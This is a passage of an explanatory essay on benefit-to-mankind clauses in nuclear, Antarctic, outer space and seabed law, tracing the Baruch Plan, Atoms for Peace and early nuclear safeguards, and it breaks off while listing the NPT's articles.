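# Promises to benefit all mankind in the law of nuclear power, Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, and what they suggest for AI

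## What the four promises say and how to test whether they bound anyone

Between 1953 and 1982, during the Cold War, governments promised that nuclear power, Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed would serve the whole world. The promises are in the 1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Each has a benefit clause, a passage under which an activity or place is to serve all countries or all mankind. All four texts are still in force, and people who want artificial intelligence to benefit everyone now cite them as precedents.

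All four promises are worded generously, but they differ greatly in how much they oblige anyone to do and in the evidence that any government gave something up because of them.

### The wording

Article II of the IAEA's statute directs the agency to try to make atomic energy contribute more, and sooner, to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world". The agency must also do what it can to ensure that its help does not further any military purpose. The statute has no preamble and no "mankind" clause like those in the other texts. The closest equivalent is a line in Article III that requires the agency to use its resources for the "greatest possible general benefit in all areas of the world", with particular attention to poorer regions. These duties fall on the agency, while Article IX leaves member states free to supply it with as much nuclear material "as they deem advisable".

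The twelve governments that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote in its preamble that it is "in the interest of all mankind" that the continent should serve peaceful purposes forever and never become "the scene or object of international discord". In the official British text, *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) keeps, "all mankind" appears twice, both times in the preamble and not in the fourteen articles.

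The Outer Space Treaty puts its benefit clause in its first article. Article I, as reproduced in *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) on the website of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", regardless of how rich or scientifically advanced they are. It adds that exploration and use "shall be the province of all mankind". The same article leaves all states free to explore, and Article II bars them from claiming any part of space as national territory. No article creates a body to decide whether a given launch benefits all countries. The closest provision is Article IX, which requires a state to consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference with their activities.

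The law of the sea convention has the most demanding clause. It concerns the Area, the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. Article 136, in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, reads, "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." Article 140 requires activities there to be "for the benefit of mankind as a whole", with particular regard to developing states. It also requires the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which organises and controls mining in the Area, to provide for "the equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits".

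| Text | Key words | Where they sit | What they cover | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world" | Article II, operative | Atomic energy | The IAEA, through its Board of Governors and General Conference |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | "in the interest of all mankind" | Preamble | The area south of 60° South | Nobody applies the preamble as such; the consultative parties run the treaty |
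| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" | Article I, operative | Exploration and use of outer space | No common body; each state judges its own conduct |
| Law of the sea convention, 1982 | "the common heritage of mankind" | Articles 136 and 140, operative | The Area and its resources | The ISA |

The last column leaves out some politics. A state earns a vote in Antarctic Treaty meetings by doing substantial research on the continent. The states that already have a vote, called consultative parties, decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep a newcomer out, as the international law blog Opinio Juris explains in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026). The treaty has a small secretariat in Buenos Aires but, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, no administrative body to oversee its implementation. The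 IAEA's statute reserves ten seats on the Board of Governors for the members most advanced in atomic technology, so the countries with the most to share help decide how it is shared.

The nuclear promise is the only one of the four that concerns a technology rather than a place, and this limits what a rule can do. Governments can agree that nobody will own the Moon because it lies outside every border, but a reactor stands on some country's soil and has an owner from the day it opens. The IAEA Statute reflects this by requiring the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Non-appropriation, the rule that no state may claim sovereignty over an area, cannot apply here, so a promise about a technology has to work through supply, training and inspection instead.

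### Preamble and operative article

A preamble states the purposes of a treaty. The numbered articles, which lawyers call operative, create the obligations, so strictly speaking a government can break an article but not the preamble.

Preambles still help lawyers interpret treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires them to read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, and the preamble is part of that context. Töpfer (2026) explains in *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, that these rules reflect customary law and so apply to older treaties too. Suppose two governments disagree over whether a navy-run radio station in Antarctica serves a peaceful purpose. The words about discord in the Antarctic Treaty's preamble would help one side argue about Article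 I, which bans military measures, but they would not make a case on their own. Even a case on Article I would reach the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agreed.

Diplomats at the time knew that the placement of the benefit clause mattered. In 1966, some states suggested putting it in the preamble of the Outer Space Treaty. The delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time) objected that this would leave the clause merely theoretical.

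The clause stayed in the body of the treaty, but that alone guarantees little. Töpfer concludes that the first paragraph of Article I is binding, but that states have never accepted that it requires them to transfer technology or share their profits. On this account, it supports cooperation, consideration for other countries and their non-exclusion. Article 140 of the law of the sea convention goes further because it names a specific benefit, money, and gives a specific body the duty to arrange the sharing. But the duty to benefit mankind applies "as specifically provided for in this Part", so its force depends on the detailed mining rules around it.

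In the Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, the weakest of the four benefit clauses introduces some of the firmest rules. The "mankind" passage creates no duty, but its aim was peace, and the treaty's articles contain detailed rules for that purpose. Article I forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V forbids nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, and Article VII opens every station to inspectors from the other consultative parties at any time.

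### Who owns a place outside every state

Lawyers have four ideas for such places, and the older two come from Roman law. Property of no one (*res nullius*) belongs to whoever takes it first, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. States once used this idea to claim land by occupying it. Property open to all (*res communis*) cannot be owned, but everybody may use it. The usual example is the high seas, where no country owns the water but a fishing boat keeps its catch.

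The Outer Space Treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" is close in meaning to property open to all. Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*, reports that the Soviet Union, in a 1973 working paper, took the phrase to mean that all states may use space in common but cannot own it jointly. Bird also cites the space lawyer Joanne Gabrynowicz, who distinguishes "province", which refers to the activities of exploration and use, from "heritage", which refers to material things. Bird thinks that in 1967 people understood "province of all mankind" mainly as a promise to share information and research.

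Common heritage of mankind is a stronger status. Nobody may own the area or its resources, and a shared body manages them and divides the proceeds. Article 137 of the law of the sea convention gives all rights in the Area's resources to mankind as a whole, "on whose behalf the Authority shall act". Bird writes that by 1969 the UN's seabed committee had found the Roman categories of very little help, and some of its members already thought the new concept required "international machinery" resembling a trust. Others complained that the concept was too new to mean anything, and were told that "before their adoption, all legal concepts are devoid of legal content".

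A company that finds nickel would have different rights under each idea. If the ground is property of no one, the company's government can claim the ground and the nickel. If the ground is open to all, the company may dig and keep the ore but can never own the site. Under the "province" formula, nobody can own the site, and the digging must in some way benefit all countries. Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty lets the company keep the ore. Under common heritage, the company needs the shared body's permission before it digs and must share part of the proceeds with others.

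Antarctica fits none of these. Several signatories already claimed parts of it, and Article IV leaves their claims unchanged. No party renounces a claim or has to recognise one, and nobody may make a new one while the treaty lasts.

### Why good compliance proves little

A government that signs a ban and keeps it may have given up nothing, because it may never have wanted to do what the ban forbids. The selection effect occurs when states sign only treaties that require what they already intended to do, so compliance is high but the treaties change little.

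The standard statement of the problem is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). It responds to the "managerial school", a group of scholars who found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement and inferred that enforcement matters little. The paper compares them to a school board member who wants to show that cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent did no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts few mistakes in either. But an orchestra that rehearses less picks easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, and she did not check what each orchestra played. Governments also choose their treaties, so they may comply without enforcement because they chose treaties that were easy to keep.

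Testing whether a treaty bound anyone requires a measure of how much it demanded. Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe this depth directly, so Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: what states were doing when they signed, or where the trend was heading.

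A model of two countries whose tariffs both start at 100 percent shows why deeper cuts need stronger enforcement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A treaty that everybody keeps and nobody enforces therefore probably requires little change from its members.

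Downs and colleagues cite as evidence the SALT agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1970s to limit nuclear arms. The first froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The second allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues concede that later treaties cut arsenals deeply with little enforcement, though they doubt that the plans of a collapsing Soviet system are a fair baseline for measuring those cuts.

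The list of American arms agreements in their appendix begins with the Antarctic Treaty and also includes the Outer Space Treaty. The argument must be applied carefully to these two because both are preventive. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* classes the Outer Space Treaty as the second of the "nonarmament" treaties, and a history on the Federation of American Scientists website quotes President Nixon in 1969 praising both for stopping an arms race "before it has a chance to start". If no state has yet done the forbidden thing, comparing later conduct with conduct at the time of signing will make any ban seem to have changed nothing, so the useful baseline is the trend in states' plans, budgets and prototypes.

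The main reply to the selection argument came out of a dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which commits governments not to restrict current payments abroad, such as those for imports. Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that signing it made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether this difference was due to the commitment itself or to the conditions that led governments to sign, and put the commitment's effect at 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that most of the gap between the two estimates came from statistical changes other than the correction for selection. They found that, within von Stein's own model, this correction lowers the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points.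 When they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories, the result was close to Simmons's original estimate.

Their theoretical point matters more for the four promises. A treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Ratification is burdensome, so mostly governments that mean to comply will sign. When circumstances change years later and breaking the promise becomes tempting, a government that staked its reputation on the treaty tries harder than others to keep it. A ban that required no sacrifice at signing can therefore begin to bind later.

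Their method is harder to apply here because it needs dozens of comparable governments, some inside the treaty and some outside. In 1967 two countries were racing to the Moon, and both signed the Outer Space Treaty. In cases like that, the evidence has to come from archives.

### Three questions

Restraint means not doing something that one wanted to do and could have done. To find out whether a rule produced it, one has to ask of each party:

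1. Did it want the forbidden thing?
2. Could it have done it?
3. Did it hold back because of the rule?

Staff plans and budget requests help answer the first question, and hardware and money help answer the second. The third is the hardest to answer because cost, technical failure or fear of a rival can also stop a project that a treaty bans.

In an invented case, three countries, Harland, Merrow and Tessia, border a frozen sea that none of them owns. They sign a treaty whose preamble dedicates the ice to all mankind. Article 1 bans missile bases on the ice, and Article 2 lets each party inspect it at any time. Twenty years later there is no base, and all three countries have complied fully with the treaty.

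Tessia's generals had studied a base before the treaty and decided that their missiles were safer at home, so Tessia gave up nothing by accepting the ban. Merrow's generals badly wanted a base, but Merrow could not have built one because it had no icebreakers. Harland had a plan, a budget and a fleet. The third question therefore applies only to Harland, and the answer is in its cabinet minutes. The rule held Harland back if ministers cancelled the base because Merrow's inspectors would have found it within a month, but not if they cancelled it because the ice kept cracking under the test platform.

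Harland may have wanted a base only because it feared that Merrow would build one. That still counts as wanting one, and in that case the inspections worked by removing the fear. The answers can also change over time. If Merrow buys icebreakers in the fifteenth year and still stays off the ice, keeping the promise now means giving something up, which it didn't before, so the questions need to be asked again.

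It also matters which rule had the effect. Harland's ministers worried about Articles 1 and 2, and nobody in the room mentioned mankind. The episode is not evidence that the benefit clause bound anyone, unless somebody can show that the clause helped to bring those articles about.

Some promises require a state to give something away, and the state breaks them by keeping it. Suppose Harland finds gas under the ice, and the treaty obliges it to pay a tenth of the revenue to landlocked countries. Harland wants to keep that money and could, since it runs the wells. If it never paid those countries before but now pays them every year, the treaty is the most likely reason. If it pays only in years when it needs their votes, it is more likely paying to win those votes.

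## From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace, 1946 to 1957

The IAEA's statute requires little of governments, partly because an earlier plan that required much more had failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and own every plant that could make material for a bomb.

### The plan for common ownership

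The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve governments to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency in Tennessee, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first bombs, was the best-known member. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

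Fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction, can fuel either a power station or a bomb. The consultants concluded that peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*). If governments ran their own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers offered little hope of security.

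So the consultants divided atomic work according to how dangerous it was. An Atomic Development Authority would control uranium supplies, make all fissile material and eventually do any research on explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. Once the plan was fully in operation, according to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, fissile stockpiles, raw materials or the plants that produced them. Any national plant for making bomb material would then be illegal, whatever its stated purpose, which would make inspection much easier. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government could still seize the ones on its soil, but other countries would see it happen and have time to respond.

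The consultants said much less about how to get there. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production and finally explosives, and the United States would release its secrets in matching stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a capable rival as much as one year of a five-year effort. Neither group set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan broke down halfway, the existing plants would still be on American soil, an advantage that Soviet readers could also recognize.

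### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not agree to eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but changed the terms of the bargain in two ways.

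Baruch wanted violators to be punished automatically. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers can veto penalties, but he insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted punishment to be swift because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the automatic punishment as a step well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

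Baruch also specified the order of disarmament, which the consultants had left to negotiation. The manufacture of bombs would stop, and existing bombs would be disposed of, only once a system of control was working and punishments were in place. Until then the United States would keep its bombs, of which it had nine in June 1946, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

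Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which were all American, and a less intrusive system of control would come afterwards. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the United States refused because it was demobilising fast and did not want to give up its deterrent while Soviet troops were in Europe.

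Gromyko also objected to losing the veto and to the Authority itself. He said his government would not let branches of the Soviet economy come "under foreign control". On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support, the plan failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

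Soviet archives suggest that no version of the plan would have succeeded. Baruch's additions, which people have often blamed for the failure, probably made refusal easier, but the objection to foreign control applied just as much to the consultants' original idea. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, discussed the talks in detail. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser had warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any verification. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and was sure that Truman would keep his.

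Both governments wanted the bomb, and neither showed restraint. The United States, which already had it, kept its weapons program going, and the Soviet Union kept working towards its own.

### How the idea of a fuel bank arose

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and American planners began to worry about the size of its arsenal. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper, assumed that Moscow would attack once it could destroy a hundred American cities. If half its bombs reached their targets, it would need 200, which it might have by mid-1954. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the fuel bank to this thinking.

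In January 1953 an advisory panel under Oppenheimer recommended that arms control aim for stockpiles too small for a surprise "knockout". It thought the Soviet Union might need as few as 600 bombs to ruin the American economy beyond recovery, or 15,000 if American air defences proved extremely effective. The panel also urged the government to be franker with the public. President Eisenhower's staff drafted several speeches about the danger, but his advisers found them too grim and he never gave them.

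In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much larger weapon, and Eisenhower then thought of a bank of fissile material to which both sides would contribute. On 10 September his national security adviser, Robert Cutler, passed the idea on. Each side would hand over the same amount, which the United States could set at a level that it could spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied a week later that the proposal deserved study but was impractical for the moment, because nobody knew how much material the Soviet Union had (Strauss, 1953, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*).

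### The speech of 8 December 1953

Eisenhower took the idea to the UN General Assembly anyway. He began by warning that the American stockpile already had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. The Soviet Union also knew how to build atomic weapons, he said, and other countries would eventually learn. Even a large lead in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

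Eisenhower said that if governments could reverse the build-up of atomic weapons, atomic energy could become a great boon, "for the benefit of all mankind". The IAEA's statute later dropped the condition about weapons.

The proposal itself, in Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, went as follows:

1. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would give natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international atomic energy agency.
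2. They would settle the ratio of their contributions in private talks.
3. The agency would store the material and guard it against seizure.
4. It would then allocate the material to agriculture, medicine and other peaceful work, and above all to electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world".

For the third step, Strauss had suggested dissolving the material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb.

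Eisenhower told the Assembly that the plan would encourage research into peaceful uses, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, show that the great powers cared about human needs, and open a new channel for talks. He conceded that the first contributions would be "small in quantity", but they could begin without a worldwide system of inspection, which Moscow had found hard to accept in Baruch's plan. Eisenhower and his staff called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor".

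### Whether the gifts could shrink the arsenals

A kilogram given to the agency could not go into a bomb, but both countries were still producing material. A country's supply for weapons would shrink only if it gave away more each year than it produced.

Smaller contributions of fissile material could still change the nuclear balance. In 1953 the United States had about 1,170 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. If each had given up the material for 50 warheads, the American supply would have fallen by about 4 percent and the Soviet supply by 42 percent. Even if the United States had given twice as much, it would have lost less than 9 percent. This difference was the proposal's attraction for Washington and a good reason for Moscow to refuse.

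Governments offered too little material for either purpose. In October 1956 Eisenhower offered the future agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match what others put in before mid-1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The IAEA now treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, so by that measure the American offer was enough for 200 bombs and the Soviet offer for two.

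During Eisenhower's eight years in office, the American arsenal grew from around 1,100 warheads to more than 18,000, according to The Conversation (2023). That is about 2,100 a year, so the five tonnes of uranium offered equalled some five weeks of growth. Warheads are a crude measure because many contained plutonium, but uranium production gives a similar result. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made roughly 480 tonnes of highly enriched uranium between 1945 and 1964, or about 25 tonnes a year, so five tonnes was about ten weeks' production at that one site.

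The Soviet government had made much the same objection in its public reply of 21 December 1953, arguing that if only a small part of the stocks went to peaceful uses, most would still go into weapons. Strauss had also warned Eisenhower that even a sizeable pool would not delay the danger for long once Moscow had perfected hydrogen bombs, which need much less fissile material for a given explosive power.

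The Kennedy administration later considered an offer on a military scale. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, March 7* records a proposal that the United States give 60,000 kilograms of fissile material and the Soviet Union 40,000, enough for about 2,400 and 1,600 bombs respectively. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, though their chairman said he could accept equal amounts. Officials settled on equal shares as an opening position, with 60 to 40 as a possible fallback.

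### What Eisenhower wanted

There is good evidence that Eisenhower meant what he said about disarmament. Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, describe a secret briefing on the first test of a full-scale hydrogen device, held in November 1952, a week after his election. Eisenhower said there that the country had no need "to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". He was speaking privately to an official with a top-secret letter, so he had no audience to impress. *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* (Eisenhower 1953), a memorandum titled by an archive, records that on 31 December 1953 he wanted work on following up the speech to begin at once.

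From 1956 he also proposed that both sides stop producing fissile material for weapons, which would have dealt with the *P* in the sum above. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* takes its title from his remark about the build-up and spread of weapons. In 1960 he put the proposal forward over his own defence secretary's objections.

The cynical reading of the Atoms for Peace speech starts from Eisenhower's nuclear weapons policy at the time. In March 1953 he and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on using atomic weapons had to go. In October, weeks before the speech, he approved a strategy that relied on a "massive atomic capability" and cut other defence spending. Three days before the speech, at a meeting with Churchill in Bermuda, he remarked that people were coming to see nuclear weapons as part of conventional armament, according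 to the Eisenhower Foundation. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019) reports that Strauss warned that Atoms for Peace would not soon take precedence over "Atoms for War".

The speech was also effective propaganda. C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, ran the drafting, and the government then distributed hundreds of thousands of pamphlets in ten languages. Officials expected to gain whether or not Moscow joined, because it would lose scarce material if it did and poorer countries would blame it if it didn't.

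Commerce and alliances also shaped American policy. A month before the speech, the Federation of American Scientists attributed Washington's new interest in civilian reactors to pressure from industry, progress in Britain and concern about the allies that supplied uranium. In 1954 Congress changed the law to let American companies sell nuclear technology abroad. A 1955 export policy aimed to keep the United States in the lead, reduce Soviet influence and secure foreign uranium.

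The two readings are compatible. Eisenhower seems to have wanted fewer bombs in the world on terms that left his country ahead. He and his Secretary of State defended the production cutoff by arguing that it would both slow the spread of weapons and preserve the American lead. Soviet officials recognized that it would preserve that lead. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his country should accept a halt when the Americans had been producing for five years longer.

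### Negotiating the statute

In private talks in 1954, Soviet diplomats asked how sharing reactors would prevent the spread of bombs, since reactors make plutonium as they run. Strauss's tanker protected the material in the bank, but not the plutonium the reactors would produce. A State Department study suggested that the agency run its own centres for making and reprocessing fuel. That would have revived part of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, but only four countries knew how to do the work and the agency did not yet exist.

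Moscow at first wanted a ban on using atomic weapons before it would discuss an agency. It dropped the condition in September 1954 and joined the negotiations the next year, because it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide and its scientists needed contact with foreigners. In July 1954 a Soviet expert commission had reported a serious lag in parts of nuclear physics and named isolation as one cause. According to an American paper, put online by the rights group ICAAD and written after the successful scientific conference in Geneva in August 1955, the Soviet Union was cooperating on peaceful uses but had not taken up the pool. The paper calls the pool the disarmament part of the proposal.

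The United States had begun drafting the agency's statute with a small group of allies and uranium suppliers. Early in 1956 the group grew to twelve, including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. The Soviet Union pressed for close ties between the agency and the United Nations. It also backed India in the most bitter dispute, which was over safeguards, the checks that would show whether a country was diverting nuclear material to weapons.

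In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, told the Americans that their conditions for a reactor were "onerous" and "more or less of an insult". The safeguards in the draft statute would apply to countries that received help but not to countries that already had the bomb. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, wanted recipients of power reactors to hand their used fuel, with the plutonium in it, to the agency. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. Under the compromise in Article XII, a country may keep, under safeguards, the plutonium it needs for peaceful work, and the agency may demand only the excess.

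NuclearPolicy101 gives three reasons for the retreat. Eisenhower wanted an agency quickly, economical nuclear power seemed at least ten years away, and his officials worried more about a huge Soviet arsenal than about small new ones. Officials did know that small new arsenals were a danger, though. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had plutonium.

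India also benefited from the rules for choosing the Board of Governors. The statute gave seats to the five members most advanced in atomic technology and to the most advanced member in each region that those five did not represent. The first five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and the regional rule added India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Two more seats went to other uranium producers and their neighbours in Europe, and one to a supplier of technical help. The General Conference elected the remaining ten of the board's 23 members.

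A conference of 81 countries approved the statute in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. It left out both provisions that Gromyko had refused in 1946. The agency did not own the plants, and if it found a violation, it could withdraw its help and report the case to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

The pool survived only as a list of offers, with the material kept in the donors' stores until somebody asked for it. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never made a joint contribution. Most countries got their reactors and fuel directly from a supplier. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States eventually sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium abroad and the Soviet Union more than 11.

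### The warheads

The US government has since declassified the size of its stockpile. The Soviet figures are estimates by outsiders, mainly the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,169 | about 120 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | about 650 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | over 8,000 |

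The American total peaked in 1967. Most of the growth resulted from plants already under construction when Eisenhower took office and from the strategy he approved before his speech, so the arsenal grew roughly as planned in 1953. The pool was supposed to keep Moscow below the number of bombs needed for a knockout blow. If the estimates are right, the Soviet arsenal had passed the figure of 600 given by Oppenheimer's panel by 1957, the year the IAEA opened.

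## Nuclear sharing and inspection from 1955 to today

Eisenhower's pool of bomb material came to almost nothing, but governments quickly began to share civilian nuclear technology. They were much slower to work out how to check its use, and usually did so after something had gone wrong.

### What the suppliers shared

In August 1955 about 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, with Homi Bhabha of India presiding. Scientists from the nuclear powers published measurements that their governments had kept secret since the war, such as how readily different atomic nuclei absorb neutrons, which reactor designers need to know. Some papers described the chemistry of separating plutonium from used fuel. The American delegation flew in a small working reactor, then sold it to Switzerland.

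Most countries began with a research reactor, which produces neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, not electricity. The United States offered to pay half the cost of one, up to $350,000, for any friendly country that signed an agreement. Turkey signed first, in June 1955, and around forty governments had followed by about 1960. Under the early agreements, the United States leased each country up to six kilograms of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent. The recipient promised to use it peacefully, keep records, admit American inspectors and return the used fuel. Six kilograms in that form was far too little for a bomb, but the United States later relaxed the limits and exported weapons-grade fuel as well.

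The United States also trained foreign engineers at a school near Chicago, and the Soviet Union trained scientists from allied countries and helped China, Egypt and Eastern Europe build reactors. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers' interest in strengthening friends and alliances explained their choice of recipients well, while concern about the spread of weapons explained very little of it.

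Governments have built more than 800 research reactors in about seventy countries. Nuclear electricity spread less widely. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted thirty-one countries with working programmes, only twelve of which made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. The others had to buy them, which later gave the suppliers some leverage.

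### CIRUS and the Indian test

In 1955 Canada offered India a large research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for it, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, after the three countries. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so CIRUS could run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel. India soon made the natural uranium fuel itself, so no foreign supplier could ask for the used fuel back. The reactor could make roughly ten kilograms of plutonium a year, of a quality well suited to weapons.

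India promised Canada in 1956 that the CIRUS reactor and its products "will be employed for peaceful purposes only". Its contract for heavy water from the United States limited the water to research into, and use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement gave anyone a right to inspect. The IAEA did not yet exist, and when it opened the following year it had no authority over the reactor.

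The reactor started up in 1960. In 1964 India opened a plant nearby to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, using a process that American scientists had published. By 1970 the United States was worried enough to tell India that it would treat any nuclear explosion, even one for a peaceful purpose, as a breach of the heavy water contract. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, sent a similar warning about the reactor in 1971. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, replied that there was no point in interpreting the agreement for a hypothetical case.

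On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing about six kilograms of plutonium from CIRUS under the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said that it had kept its promise. The argument had some basis at the time, because both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing gas. But such explosives could also destroy a city, and in 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

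Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days and ended it for good in 1976. American officials at first suggested that their heavy water had leaked away over the years and that India had replaced it. They later conceded that some of it had probably remained in the reactor. The United States continued to supply fuel to an Indian power station for several years.

India had the will and the means to carry out the explosion, and did so despite two written promises. The promises may have affected what the government called the device and perhaps its decision not to test again until 1998, though the loss of foreign help could explain that decision just as well.

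### From single reactors to whole countries

The IAEA's own safeguards began in 1959, when Japan asked it for three tons of natural uranium. Its first general rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Between 1964 and 1968 it extended them to large reactors, fuel factories, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors could check only the particular reactors or shipments that a supplier or the owner had placed under the rules, along with any plutonium they produced. India's American-built power station at Tarapur was under safeguards, while the CIRUS reactor, on the same coast, was not.

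The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, replaced this for most countries. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive, which closed the loophole that India would use in 1974. India had refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and Israel and Pakistan also stayed out.

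Three articles set out the exchange:

- Article III requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Exporters may supply material and specialised equipment to such countries only under safeguards.
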